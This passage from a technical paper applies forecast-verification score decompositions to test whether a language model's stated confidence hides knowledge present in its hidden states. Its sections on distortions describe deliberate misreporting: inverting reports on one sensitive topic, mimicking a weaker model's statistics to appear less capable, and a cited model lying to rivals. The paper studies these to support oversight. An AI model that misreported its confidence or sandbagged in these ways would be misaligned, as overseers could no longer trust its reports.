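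The missing term is also the difference between two discriminations. The DSC of a model that reported qₕ would be the variance of qₕ, and the DSC of the actual reports is the variance of c. The difference is the average of (c − qₕ)², which is Bröcker's formula for two forecasters when one's reports are sufficient for the other's. Computing it requires the hidden states as well as the reports and outcomes.

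The informed model in the last row loses nothing between hidden state and report, although its report of 0.67 is far too high. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado prove that for a strictly proper score, the loss between two levels is zero exactly when the less informative level determines the probability at the more informative one. The report therefore has to determine qₕ but doesn't have to equal it. Bad reporting shows up as MCB if different cases still get different reports, and as missing DSC if they get the same report.

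### Reports that contain chance

The chain assumes that the hidden state determines the report, which is not true of most verbalized confidence. The model samples the tokens of its stated confidence, so the same hidden state can lead to "90%" on one attempt and "70%" on the next. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) collected repeated confidence ratings for the same questions. The standard deviation of ratings by Anthropic's Claude for the same question averaged 0.021 on MMLU-Pro and 0.127 on GPQA, two sets of exam questions.

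Adding the random draw to the hidden-state level restores the nesting, because the hidden state and the draw together determine the report. Gneiting and Ranjan's framework already includes a suitable variable, a random number between 0 and 1 that is independent of the outcome and of all the forecasters' information. They use it to define a calibration check for forecast distributions with jumps. Because of this independence, the probability of the outcome given both the hidden state and the random number is still qₕ, and all four lines of the chain keep their form.

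Suppose a model's hidden states separate the two halves, but it writes the accurate report (0.9 or 0.1) only three-quarters of the time and the other number otherwise. Its recalibrated reports are 0.7 and 0.3. The MCB is 0.04, the loss between hidden state and report is 0.12, and the remaining uncertainty is 0.09, so this model too has a Brier score of 0.25.

The repair requires that the draw not influence the outcome. This holds if the outcome is the truth of a given statement. If the outcome is whether the model's own answer is correct, the random draws that produce the answer affect the outcome, so the researcher has to take the hidden state after the model has written the answer. When a model states its confidence before answering, the number it happens to write may influence the answer, and then the draw is not independent of the outcome.

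### Information within reach

Taken literally, the hidden-state level overstates what models know. A hidden state consists of thousands of numbers, and different prompts usually produce different hidden states. A reader with unlimited computing power could then reconstruct the prompt from the hidden state and work out anything that follows from it. For example, if a prompt asks whether 1,022,117 is prime and the hidden state retains the digits, the reader could work out that it is not, because it equals 1,009 times 1,013, but few people would say that the model therefore knows the answer.

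A useful definition of what a model knows has to limit how its hidden state can be read. *Before the Choice* cites an information-theoretic view on which a probe's performance estimates the information accessible in a hidden state. A researcher can choose a type of probe, such as a linear one, and use the probe's output together with the report as the middle level of the chain. Because this level includes the report, the levels are nested and the decomposition is exact. The loss between the report and this level measures what the probe adds to the report, which can never exceed what the full hidden state would add.

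This is close to conditional probing, which *How High Is 0.6?* (2026) describes as measuring what a representation adds beyond a baseline. With the report as the baseline, it measures knowledge missing from the report. *Before the Choice* also calls for a comparison with what can be reconstructed from the input. If a simple classifier given only the prompt does as well as the probe, the hidden state may just re-encode the prompt.

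How much a model "knows" in this sense depends on the type of probe. A more powerful probe can find more, but it may also compute some of the answer itself, as it would if it factored the number.

### Ranking correct answers above incorrect ones

Gekhman and colleagues define knowledge by ranking instead of by probability. For a factual question, they pair every correct answer with every plausible incorrect one. The model's knowledge of the fact, K, is the share of pairs in which the correct answer gets the higher score, averaged over different wordings of the question. K depends on the function used to score the answers. External scoring functions may use only the model's token probabilities, while internal ones may also use hidden states. The model has hidden knowledge if some internal function gives a sufficiently higher average K than every external function. The definition also rules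 out fitting the scoring function on the fact being tested, so that what a probe learns from its labels is not counted as the model's knowledge.

One of their examples is the question of which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus made by Volvo Buses. B58 is also the name of a BMW engine. Of the six candidate answers for Gemma 2 9B, two were correct ("Volvo" and "Volvo Buses") and four were wrong, which gives eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. The probability of producing the answer ranked three pairs correctly, P(True) ranked five and the probe ranked all eight. The probe gave "Volvo" a probability of only 0.08, just above the 0.065 for "BMW Group", but K depends only on the order. The grouping loss also doesn't measure how accurate the original probabilities are, since it compares recalibrated ones.

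K compares answers to the same question, while DSC pools all cases. Suppose a signal is 0.9 for every candidate answer to easy questions, where nine in ten candidates are right, and 0.1 for every candidate answer to hard ones, where one in ten is. Its DSC is 0.16, but its K is zero because all answers to a question are tied. The signal tracks how hard a question is, but not which answer is right. Similarly, Gekhman and colleagues point out that probes that classify single statements may succeed because of a representation of uncertainty, and that recognizing a wrong answer does not require knowing the right one.

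The chain has an advantage over comparing K values when the report and the probe contain different information. If each ranks three quarters of the pairs correctly but they fail on different pairs, their K values are equal, so the comparison shows no hidden knowledge. Someone with both could still predict better than someone with only the report, and this difference would appear in the chain as a loss between the report and the combined level.

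Neither definition requires a model to know related facts. Gekhman and colleagues acknowledge that knowing Paris is the capital of France may also require knowing that Paris is in France, but they leave checking this to later work.

### Belief, coherence and use

Herrmann and Levinstein require more before they call something inside a model a belief. They propose four standards, which a representation can meet to different degrees. Accuracy requires the representation to be mostly right on questions where the model should have true beliefs and, if it expresses degrees of belief, to do well under a strictly proper score. Coherence requires it to be logically consistent and to stay the same when a statement is reworded. Uniformity requires the same method of reading it to work across subjects. Use requires the model to rely on it, as one relies on a belief, to determine its output.

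Grouping loss concerns only information that bears on accuracy. Each statement has its own hidden state, and nothing in the chain requires the probabilities for a statement and its negation to sum to 1. A probe can therefore add a great deal to the report on one set of statements and fail on their negations. Herrmann and Levinstein found this earlier in probes trained for accuracy. On common facts, the probes' accuracy fell from over 80 percent to between 40 and 60 percent once the data included negated statements, even when they had been trained on some other negations.

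Coherence alone is also too weak. A representation of what most Westerners believe could be about as coherent as a representation of what is true, and the two would nearly always agree on settled questions.

To test whether a model uses a representation, a researcher has to change the hidden state and see whether the model's behaviour changes. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine a model that must choose between an umbrella, a newspaper and an apple before going out in the rain. If shifting its representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsehood makes it choose the newspaper, that is evidence that the model uses the representation as a belief.

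Information can be present in a model and still fail this test. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) studied vision models that count the objects in an image. In the final layer, probes could read the count from the hidden states for the objects, so someone who read it could reduce their loss, but replacing those states no longer changed the model's prediction. In the middle layers, replacing the corresponding states did change the prediction, although probes found little information about the count there.

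A probe's accuracy in reading a property is a poor guide to whether the model uses that property. According to *Response-Relevant Information Is Not Sufficient for Neural Training-State Equivalence* (2026), Elazar and colleagues removed properties from models' hidden states in 2021 and measured how the models' behaviour changed. They found no correlation between how well a probe could read a property and how much the model relied on it for its task.

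*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) examined trials in which a model had chosen the wrong value from about 50 candidates. A linear probe on the final layer recovered the correct value with an accuracy of 0.739, about 37 times chance. The paper takes this as evidence that the information was present but not used. The probe's result shows only that it was present, since a model could have used the correct value and still given a wrong answer.

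Herrmann and Levinstein note that true beliefs help a deceiver as much as an honest speaker, so a model that uses information need not report it truthfully. Jayabahu's model told its rivals the opposite of the flag's value on every evaluated trial, which it could not have done without using that value. An overseer who wants better predictions can benefit from any information a probe finds, whether or not the model uses it. But to accuse the model of concealment, one also needs evidence that the information influences what the model does.

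## Which distortions can be told apart from ignorance

When a model's reports convey less information than its hidden state contains, whether an overseer can detect this from reports and outcomes depends on how the model distorts its reports. Some distortions leave discrimination (DSC) unchanged, so the information stays visible, while others produce exactly the numbers that an ignorant model would.

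The informed model from the earlier examples is a convenient test case because we know what information it has. That information separates the half of the statements that are true with probability 0.9 from the half that are true with probability 0.1. The distortions below change only the model's reports, so uncertainty (UNC) stays at 0.25 and only miscalibration (MCB) and discrimination (DSC) can vary.

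### Distorting the informed model's reports

| Distortion | Report for likely half | Report for unlikely half | MCB | DSC | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 | 0.90 |
| Exaggeration | 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.008 | 0.160 | 0.098 | 0.90 |
| Understatement | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.090 | 0.160 | 0.180 | 0.90 |
| Nearly equal reports | 0.51 | 0.50 | 0.156 | 0.160 | 0.246 | 0.90 |
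| Full inversion | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.730 | 0.10 |
| Always 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.50 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.250 | 0.50 |
| Inversion on one of two equal topics | 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.1 or 0.9 | 0.160 | 0 | 0.410 | 0.50 |

Exaggeration makes each report 0.09 too extreme, which adds 0.09², or about 0.008, to the MCB. Under the log score, the same exaggeration adds 0.144 because that score heavily penalizes a report of 0.99 for a false statement. Under both scores, however, the DSC is the same as for accurate reports.

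The model that reports 0.51 and 0.50 has a Brier score of 0.246, hardly better than the 0.25 of a model that always reports 0.5. But its DSC is as high as the accurate model's, because a difference of 0.01 is enough to separate the two halves. Rounding the reports to one decimal place would make them all 0.5 and reduce the DSC to zero.

Full inversion produces the worst score in the table and still leaves the DSC at 0.16, because the two halves continue to get different reports. Prati and Johari point out that DSC ignores the direction of the relationship between reports and outcomes. In their extreme case, a classifier reports 0 for everything true and 1 for everything false. Its DSC equals UNC, the highest possible value, and its MCB is 1. AUROC does depend on direction and falls from 0.90 to 0.10 when the informed model inverts its reports. (Isotonic regression, which only allows corrections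 that preserve the order of the reports, would also give a different verdict on inversion.)

*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* describes a similar forecaster who predicts a number instead of a probability. The outcome is the sum of two independent random terms, each with mean 0 and variance 1. The forecaster observes the first term but reports it with the wrong sign. The mean squared error is 5, compared with 2 for a forecaster who knows nothing and always predicts 0. The decomposition gives a DSC of 1, the same as for someone who reports the first term correctly, and an MCB of 4. Changing the sign of every forecast would reduce the error from 5 to 1.

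If the informed model always reports 0.9, all the statements form a single group in which half are true. The MCB is (0.9 − 0.5)², or 0.16, and the DSC is 0. An ignorant model that always reports 0.9 gets the same values.

Inversion on a single topic can reduce the DSC to 0. Suppose half of the statements are about chemistry and half about history, with likely and unlikely statements equally common in both. The model reports accurately on chemistry and inverts its reports on history. It gives 0.9 to the likely statements about chemistry and the unlikely ones about history, and half of these are true. It gives 0.1 to the remaining statements, and half of those are also true. Both recalibrated reports are therefore 0.5, so the DSC is 0.

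Separate calculations for the two topics recover the information:

| Statements | MCB | DSC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemistry | 0 | 0.160 | 0.090 |
| History | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.730 |
| Average of the two topics | 0.320 | 0.160 | 0.410 |
| Both topics pooled | 0.160 | 0 | 0.410 |

Pooling lowers MCB and DSC by 0.16 each. The two terms enter the Brier score with opposite signs, so these changes cancel and the score does not show that either term has fallen.

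Misreporting is harder to notice when it affects fewer statements. If history made up only a tenth of the statements, the pooled MCB would be 0.006 and the pooled DSC 0.102. The Brier score would be 0.064 worse than with accurate reporting, and 0.058 of this would appear as lost discrimination. If we saw only the pooled values, a model that inverted every report on one sensitive topic would look well calibrated and a little less knowledgeable.

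### One-to-one and many-to-one distortions

We call the report that accurately expresses the model's information its honest report, and we assume the model replaces each honest report r with a stated report t(r).

If t is one-to-one, different honest reports always become different stated reports. The same cases stay together in the same groups, so every recalibrated report c and every share w stays as it was. The DSC depends only on these, so it doesn't change, and the whole effect on the score goes into the miscalibration:

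MCB = Σ w d(t(r), c).

Foster and Hart describe such a change as relabelling the bins. They show that the refinement score, UNC − DSC, is the lowest Brier score that any relabelling can achieve. Their labels do not have to be numbers, so a forecast may be "a nice day" or "a red day". If the informed model wrote "blue" for every likely statement and "green" for every unlikely one, its DSC would still be 0.16, but nobody could compute its MCB without first assigning a number to each word.

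The rule holds for every proper score, because a one-to-one distortion changes the forecast but leaves its information intact.

Researchers sometimes apply such a transformation. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) split the Brier scores of several kinds of self-assessment by language models, including ratings of confidence, ability and the effort a task would take. High effort suggests a model will fail, so the researchers reversed the effort scale to make high values predict success. By the one-to-one rule, this reversal can change the MCB of the effort ratings but not their DSC.

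If t is many-to-one, some groups merge. Suppose two groups have shares w₁ and w₂ and outcome frequencies c₁ and c₂. Under the Brier score, giving both groups the same report lowers the DSC by

w₁w₂(c₁ − c₂)² / (w₁ + w₂).

Merging the two halves of the running example loses 0.25 · 0.8² = 0.16, which is all of the discrimination. Bröcker gives the general formula for two forecasters when one's reports are a function of the other's. The loss is zero only if the merged groups have the same outcome frequency, and Foster and Hart note that joining two such bins leaves the refinement score unchanged.

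Many distortions merge only some of the groups. Suppose a model can sort statements into four equal groups with probabilities of 0.1, 0.3, 0.7 and 0.9. If it reports these honestly, its DSC is 0.10. If it states 0.9 for the top two groups, the DSC falls only to 0.095, because those groups have similar probabilities. If it states 0.9 for the top three, the DSC falls to 0.053. Verbalized confidence often looks like this. In the tests by Ghosh and colleagues, most numerical replies were 90 or higher, so any differences in the models' information about those cases had to show up within a narrow range of numbers or be lost.

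The description so far doesn't cover inversion on one topic, because the stated report then depends on the topic as well as on the honest report. The distortion is one-to-one within each topic but many-to-one over all the statements, since a stated 0.9 can stand for an honest 0.9 about chemistry or an honest 0.1 about history. The test is whether statements with different true probabilities end up with the same report, for whatever reason. Randomly swapping reports also mixes such statements, and it damages both terms.

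### Why low discrimination does not show ignorance

A DSC of zero has at least two possible explanations in these examples, and no better formula can decide between them. The argument for this has two premises:

1. Every term of the split depends only on how often each report occurs and how often outcome 1 occurs with it.
2. For an informed model that gives the same report to statements it could distinguish, there is a possible ignorant model whose reports and outcomes occur together in exactly the same way.

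All the terms therefore have the same values for both models, so nobody can use the split to tell which one they have.

The first premise follows from the derivation of the split, which uses only the joint distribution of forecast and outcome. Bröcker makes the same observation about the expected score of any forecast. Meteorologists have long treated this distribution as the basic object of evaluation, and Murphy and Winkler (1987) based *A general framework for forecast verification* on it.

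The conclusion therefore also applies to ECE, AUROC and calibration curves, which use the same data as MCB and DSC and are the same for both models. *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) notes that DSC, as a variance, leaves out the rest of the distribution of the recalibrated reports. The full distribution would not distinguish the models either, because the recalibrated report is 0.5 for every statement in both cases. A larger sample would not help, since the estimates for both models would converge to the same values.

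We can support the second premise by constructing the ignorant model. The informed model that always reports 0.9 has an ignorant counterpart that also always reports 0.9. The counterpart of the model that inverts on history tosses a coin for each statement and reports 0.9 or 0.1. Both models give each report to half of the statements, and half of those statements are true. The model with four levels of information that states 0.9 for the top three has a counterpart that can recognize only the lowest group and states 0.9 for everything else. The same construction works for any reports, because we can always imagine a second model whose hidden state contains the stated number and no other information about the statement.

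If an informed forecaster's reports are sufficient for an ignorant forecaster's, the informed forecaster can deliberately imitate the ignorant one. Bröcker suggests learning from an archive how often the ignorant forecaster gives each forecast when the informed one gives a particular value, then drawing a forecast at random with those frequencies. A model could use this method to appear less capable, matching every statistic of a weaker model, as long as it had information about how the weaker model behaved.

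A high DSC, measured on enough cases to rule out luck, shows that the model has information that separates true statements from false ones. This is because reports cannot contain more information about the outcome than the hidden states behind them, so the DSC of the reports is a lower limit on the DSC that someone could achieve with the full hidden state. It is not an upper limit, so a low DSC does not show that the model lacks such information. Even when the DSC is high, the information might be shallow, for example if the model has merely learned that statements containing "always" tend to be false.

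*The Murphy Decomposition and the Calibration-Resolution Principle* lists three possible reasons for a low DSC: the forecaster fails to use available information, has too little information, or faces an outcome that nobody could predict. It concludes that telling these reasons apart requires detailed knowledge of the forecasting method and the information available to it. For settled factual questions, only the first two reasons apply.

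The second premise doesn't restrict how the informed model reports. A model that always minimized its expected penalty under a strictly proper score would give different reports for statements to which it assigned different probabilities. A DSC of zero would then show that its probabilities did not separate true statements from false ones. So the argument doesn't apply to a model known to report this way. But reports and outcomes can't establish that a model reports this way, because the ignorant and informed models are both perfectly calibrated when they always report 0.5.

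Background knowledge can still make one explanation more plausible. Suppose a model reliably distinguishes true statements from false ones about bacteria and plant diseases but gives the same probability to every statement about dangerous viruses. An overseer may reasonably suspect that it is withholding information. That suspicion rests on the model's performance in related subjects, since its reports on viruses would be the same if the developers had removed that subject from the training data.

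### Collecting more than one report per statement

The first premise limits the evidence to one report and one outcome for each statement, so researchers can try to get around the argument by obtaining another kind of report, repeating the question under different conditions, or recording what each statement is about.

A second report can double the DSC. Charpentier and Fernandes Machado give an example with two scores, each of which is 0.25 or 0.75, with all four combinations equally common. The outcome is never 1 when both scores are 0.25, always 1 when both are 0.75, and 1 half the time when they differ. Each score alone is perfectly calibrated and has a DSC of 0.0625. The pair has a DSC of 0.125 because the two scores together determine the outcome in half the cases.

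Language models can supply such additional reports. In *Beyond Confidence*, the effort ratings covered the entire scale and varied far more than the ratings of confidence and ability. A wider spread can help separate cases, but it improves discrimination only if cases with different ratings also have different success rates. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) compared the verbalized confidence of two reasoning models with a probe of their hidden states on the same tasks. For both models, the probe had an MCB close to zero and a higher DSC than verbalized confidence, which was too high. The researchers could not have learned from verbalized confidence alone that the hidden states contained more information.

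Repeating a question in different circumstances helps if the model's distortion depends on them. Jayabahu's model told rivals the opposite of the flag's value. Its answers can be treated as reports of 0 or 1 for the statement "the flag is 1". If it always told allies the truth and both flag values were equally common, pooling equal numbers of trials with allies and rivals would give a DSC of 0 and an MCB of 0.25, the same as for a model that guessed at random. Asking about the same flag once as an ally and once as a rival would expose the inversion, because the two answers would always differ.

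Changing the format can have a similar effect. The models that Ghosh and colleagues tested sometimes passed on questions for which they had stated high confidence. If the models passed mainly on questions they would have got wrong, the passes would separate cases that the stated confidence had grouped together.

The impossibility argument applies again if the model distorts all of its reports, because the whole list of answers about a statement can be treated as a single report. If the list is the same for likely and unlikely statements, an ignorant model could have produced it. Adding a question in another format helps only if the model answers it differently for likely and unlikely statements. The informed model and the ignorant one do differ in their hidden states, by definition, but a researcher needs a probe that can find the difference.

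Recording the topic adds a third variable to the reports and outcomes. Weather forecasters already use a third variable to find conditions in which their forecasts go wrong. Allen, Ferro and Kwasniok (2023), in *A conditional decomposition of proper scores*, split proper scores in a way that shows how forecast biases depend on the circumstances. They applied this to the Swiss weather service's forecasts of whether daily maximum temperatures would exceed various thresholds. They used the results to choose what information to add when correcting the forecasts statistically, and the corrected forecasts were better.

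Grouping the data differently can change the diagnosis even when the total score stays the same. Prati and Johari study classifiers that assign several labels to each example. They split the same Brier score both by label and by example, and find that a classifier can be well calibrated for each label but badly calibrated within individual examples.

Conditioning on topic works only if the researcher records the variable on which the distortion depends. A model might invert its reports whenever a statement has an odd number of letters. A researcher who knew this could separate the odd statements from the even ones and recover the full DSC of 0.16. If the researcher split the data by topic instead, odd and even statements would probably be equally common in every topic, and DSC would be near 0 throughout. Trying every possible variable doesn't solve the problem, because with enough arbitrary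 groupings, reports and outcomes will be correlated in some of them by chance. Grouping by topic also doesn't help with a model that reports 0.9 for everything, because its DSC is 0 within every topic.

### False belief or false report

Even when the DSC is high, its cause can be unclear. Two models might both report 0.1 for the likely statements and 0.9 for the unlikely ones. The first can tell the two halves apart but has the probabilities the wrong way round, and it sincerely reports what it believes. The second has the right probabilities and deliberately reports the opposite.

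| Model | Belief about likely half | Report for likely half | MCB | DSC | Brier score | Brier score expected by the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sincere but mistaken | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.730 | 0.090 |
| Deliberately inverted | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.640 | 0.160 | 0.730 | 0.730 |

The two models' scores differ only in the last column. Both models get a bad score of 0.73, which is what an outside observer sees. The mistaken model's expected score, calculated from its own beliefs, is 0.09, while the deceptive model's is 0.73.

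Sincere inversion could easily arise if a model learned a rule backwards. Suppose high values in a blood test indicate a disease, but a model has learned that low values do. It would sort the patients as well as an expert but assign the wrong risk to every group. A doctor with enough past cases could correct its reports and use them, but it would still be strange to say that the model knew which patients were ill. A high DSC therefore shows that a model has useful information, but does not show that its beliefs are true.

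In meteorology, Murphy (1993), in *What is a good forecast?*, distinguished consistency, the match between forecasters' judgements and their forecasts, from quality, the match between forecasts and observations. The WWRP/WGNE Joint Working Group on Forecast Verification Research describes consistency as agreement with the forecaster's best judgement, given what the forecaster knows. The mistaken model is perfectly consistent and the deceptive one is not, but their forecasts have the same quality. MCB and DSC are both parts of quality. Measuring consistency requires a record of the judgement itself, which reports and outcomes do not contain.

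The same ambiguity affects the milder distortions. A model that reports 0.99 where 0.9 would be accurate may be overconfident, or it may believe 0.9 and exaggerate. A model that always reports 0.9 may hold the same belief about every statement, even though its hidden state distinguishes them, or it may hold different beliefs and conceal them. The term "miscalibration" covers all these cases, so a high MCB alone is not evidence of dishonesty.

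For someone who only wants better predictions, the cause may not matter at first. Swapping 0.1 and 0.9 corrects the mistaken model's reports and the deceptive model's equally well, reducing the Brier score from 0.73 to 0.09. The cause matters once circumstances change, because a deceptive model may begin to report truthfully when it has a different questioner or goal. The same swap would then invert its accurate reports and raise the score from 0.09 back to 0.73.

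## Estimating the components from data

The examples so far used exact outcome frequencies. A real test has a limited number of cases. When few of them share a report, the researcher has to decide which reports to group together, and that decision can determine whether a model appears to know anything.

Grouping is easiest for verbalized confidence, because models reuse the same numbers. Igoe, Grand and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Know What Compelling Scientific Evidence Looks Like?*, collected 13,056 stated probabilities from each of several models and found fewer than 100 distinct values per model. Token probabilities and probes produce nearly continuous values, so almost every case may have a different value.

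### Sorting reports into bins

Suppose a model gives eight different reports:

| Report | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |

Half of the outcomes are 1, so the uncertainty (UNC) is 0.25. The Brier score is also 0.25, the same as for a model that always reports 0.5. The usual way to estimate the other terms is to sort the reports into bins of equal width, as for the expected calibration error (ECE), and treat each bin as one group.

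| Grouping | MCB | DSC | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two bins | 0.0625 | 0 | −0.0625 |
| Four bins | 0.1475 | 0.125 | −0.0225 |
| One bin per report | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |

With two bins the model seems to know nothing, and with one bin per report it seems to know everything. The last column is the part of the Brier score that MCB − DSC + UNC fails to account for. It equals

V − 2C,

where V is the variance of the reports within a bin and C is their covariance with the outcomes within the bin, both averaged over all cases. Prati and Johari explain that the binned split is exact only for a rounded model, which replaces every report with its bin's average. If higher reports within a bin go with more 1s, rounding discards that information.

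The leftover can contain all of a model's information. The informed model that reports 0.51 for likely statements and 0.50 for unlikely ones has a discrimination (DSC) of 0.16. With ten equal bins, both reports fall in the bin from 0.5 to 0.6, where half of the statements are true. The estimated DSC is then 0 and the estimated miscalibration (MCB) is almost 0, as we would expect from an ignorant model. The model's information appears only in the leftover, which is −0.004.

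In real data, the leftover can be small and still matter for MCB. In the figures Ghosh and colleagues give for verbalized confidence on 842 questions, the three terms add up to 0.1724, while the Brier score is 0.1713. The difference of 0.0011 is small compared with the DSC of 0.032, but it is more than half the MCB of 0.0017.

The number of bins can also change the result of a comparison. With 15 bins, Ghosh and colleagues' probe had a clearly higher ECE than verbalized confidence (0.050 against 0.037). With 10 bins, the two were almost equal (0.034 against 0.033). Dimitriadis and colleagues plotted rain forecasts for Niamey, Niger, with 9, 10 and 11 bins and got three very different calibration curves from the same 86 days.

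Wide bins hide miscalibration because reports that are too high cancel reports that are too low in the same bin. More data does not solve this if the number of bins stays fixed. Narrow bins can exaggerate miscalibration because each contains few cases, so its outcome frequency differs from the true one by chance. These chance errors are squared, so positive and negative ones do not cancel. Their average square in a bin of n cases is c(1 − c)/n, where c is now the true frequency.

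A perfectly calibrated model can therefore have a positive estimated MCB. Suppose it uses the ten reports 0.05, 0.15 and so on up to 0.95, with ten cases each. Its true MCB is 0, but the estimate averages about 0.017. DSC has a similar bias. If a model chooses its reports at random for 100 statements, each with an even chance of being true, its estimated DSC with ten bins averages 0.0225. With 10,000 statements, the average falls to about 0.0002.

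Researchers can estimate the chance error and subtract it. *Simulations evaluating resampling methods for causal discovery* (2019) uses one such correction, by Christopher Ferro and Thomas Fricker, who showed that the standard estimates are biased. The correction reduces the bias in the MCB estimate, but the corrected value can be negative when the true MCB is near zero. Researchers also still have to choose the bins.

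### The CORP method

In 2021 Dimitriadis and colleagues proposed CORP, a method that determines the bins from the data. The name stands for consistent, optimally binned, reproducible and based on the pool-adjacent-violators algorithm. The method assumes that the outcome frequency never falls as the report rises. Among all recalibrations that respect this order, the algorithm finds the one with the best score on the data. This procedure is isotonic regression, which researchers also use to correct reports on new cases.

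For the eight cases above, the algorithm works as follows:

1. Sort the cases by report and take each outcome as the first estimate: 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.
2. The second estimate is higher than the third, which violates the order. Replace both with their average: 0, ½, ½, 1, 0, 0, 1, 1.
3. The fourth is higher than the fifth, so average those too: 0, ½, ½, ½, ½, 0, 1, 1.
4. The sixth is lower than the pair before it. Pool all three cases: 0, ½, ½, ⅓, ⅓, ⅓, 1, 1.
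5. The new group is now lower than the second and third cases. Pool all five: 0, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, ⅖, 1, 1.

No violations remain, so these are the recalibrated reports. The algorithm has grouped the five reports from 0.2 to 0.7 into one bin, where two of the five outcomes are 1.

CORP then defines the components as differences between the score S of the original reports, the score S_c of the recalibrated reports, and the score S_b of always reporting the base rate.

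MCB = S − S_c = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10
DSC = S_b − S_c = 0.25 − 0.15 = 0.10
UNC = S_b = 0.25

MCB − DSC + UNC equals S by definition, so there is no remainder. Neither MCB nor DSC can be negative, because the algorithm finds the best-scoring recalibration among those that never reverse the order of the reports, and these include keeping the original reports and replacing them all with the base rate. The same recalibrated reports are optimal under every proper score, so this also holds for the log score. If reports repeat and higher reports already have higher outcome frequencies, CORP gives the same terms as Murphy's formula.

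The Niamey forecasts show how the decomposition can separate a forecast's information from bad reporting. Forecasts from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had a Brier score of 0.266, worse than the 0.244 from always forecasting the base rate, because their miscalibration (MCB, 0.066) outweighed their discrimination (DSC, 0.044). A statistically corrected version scored better (0.232) even though its DSC was lower (0.030), because its MCB was only 0.018.

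CORP removes the need to choose bins but still fits some chance patterns. *Training Negatives Still Matter After Calibrating Answerability Readouts* (2026), which applies CORP to signals from language models, warns that the fit can be too optimistic on small samples. A model that gives 100 different random reports gets an average DSC of about 0.010 under CORP, roughly half the average with ten bins. With eight reports the average is 0.054, so the DSC of 0.10 in the example is weak evidence of knowledge.

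*Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) avoids isotonic regression for this reason. It recalibrates with a straight line, which overfits less and makes it possible to test whether two forecasters have equal MCB or equal DSC. The paper compares professionals' and consumers' forecasts of US inflation. The professionals had better scores, but the differences were usually not statistically significant. The new tests showed similar calibration but a significant difference in discrimination. Testing DSC separately can therefore detect a difference in information that a test of the total score misses.

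### The cost of preserving order

The fully inverted model reports 0.1 for the likely statements and 0.9 for the unlikely ones. The outcome frequency falls as the report rises, so CORP pools all the statements and recalibrates both reports to 0.5.

| Method | MCB | DSC | UNC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One bin per report | 0.64 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.73 |
| CORP | 0.48 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.73 |

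Both methods are exact here. They differ by 0.16 in each term because only the first allows a correction that reverses the order, so even unlimited data would not remove the difference.

*Are You Sure Your LLM Is Sure?* (Dey, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) calls this difference the pooling gap. It is the average squared distance between the true outcome frequencies and the best approximation to them that never decreases as the report rises. In the paper's example, outcomes are grades that allow half credit, and equally common reports of 0, 0.5 and 1 have average outcomes of 0, 1 and 0.5. The best non-decreasing approximation is 0, 0.75 and 0.75. The pooling gap is therefore 1/24, a quarter of the discrimination of 1/6 that an unrestricted correction would find. Reports and outcomes are positively correlated in this example, so a positive correlation does not rule out a gap.

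CORP is appropriate when people will use the reports in their given order, such as to send the least confident answers to a human reviewer. A reviewer who relied on the inverted model's order would check the wrong answers, so a DSC of 0 correctly indicates that the order is useless. CORP is also sensible when there are few cases and no reason to suspect inversion. Dimitriadis and colleagues point out that practitioners routinely dismiss a falling calibration curve as an artifact.

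The unrestricted estimate is a better measure of what a model knows, because the inverted reports do separate the two halves. This matters most when a model may be misreporting deliberately. An overseer can calculate both estimates and treat a large gap between them as a sign of inversion, if the gap also appears on new cases. For the fully inverted model, rerunning CORP with every report r replaced by 1 − r recovers the DSC of 0.16. If a model reverses only part of the scale, the overseer needs bins or another flexible method.

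### Finding differences among equal reports

None of these estimators can detect information that the model left out of its reports. Detecting it requires further data about each case, such as its text or the model's hidden state. Perez-Lebel and colleagues use such data to estimate a lower bound on the grouping loss, the score lost because cases with different true probabilities received the same report.

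Their method divides cases with equal reports into regions and compares the outcome frequencies. For example, the silent model reports 0.5 for everything, although its hidden states separate the likely statements, which are true 90% of the time, from the unlikely ones, which are true 10% of the time. A researcher might find an imperfect dividing line in the hidden states, with three quarters of the statements on one side likely and three quarters of those on the other side unlikely. The outcome frequencies would then be 0.7 and 0.3, and their variance around 0.5 would give a lower bound of 0.04 on the grouping loss. The true grouping loss is 0.16, and the remaining 0.12 is variation within the two regions, which a better division could reveal. A division unrelated to the truth would give a bound of 0.

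Perez-Lebel and colleagues first sort the reports into bins. Within each bin, they fit a decision tree to half of the cases to look for regions with different outcome frequencies, then measure those frequencies on the other half. They correct the resulting estimate by subtracting the chance variation between regions and the variation that arises because a bin contains slightly different reports. In simulations with known probabilities and enough regions, the corrected bound came close to the true grouping loss, while the uncorrected estimate was much too high.

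The method was tested on 15 image classifiers, with cases divided according to the output of the next-to-last layer. Most of the classifiers had substantial grouping loss on unusual renderings of familiar objects, such as paintings, toys and tattoos, and recalibration did not remove it. The tests found little or none on ordinary photographs. A language model that sorted questions by topic showed the same pattern, with grouping loss on five topics it had not been trained on and no evidence of it on five topics it had.

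Because the regions came from hidden states, a positive bound shows that those states contained information about the outcome that was missing from the reports. A bound near zero may mean that the grouping loss is small or that the tree failed to find the right regions.

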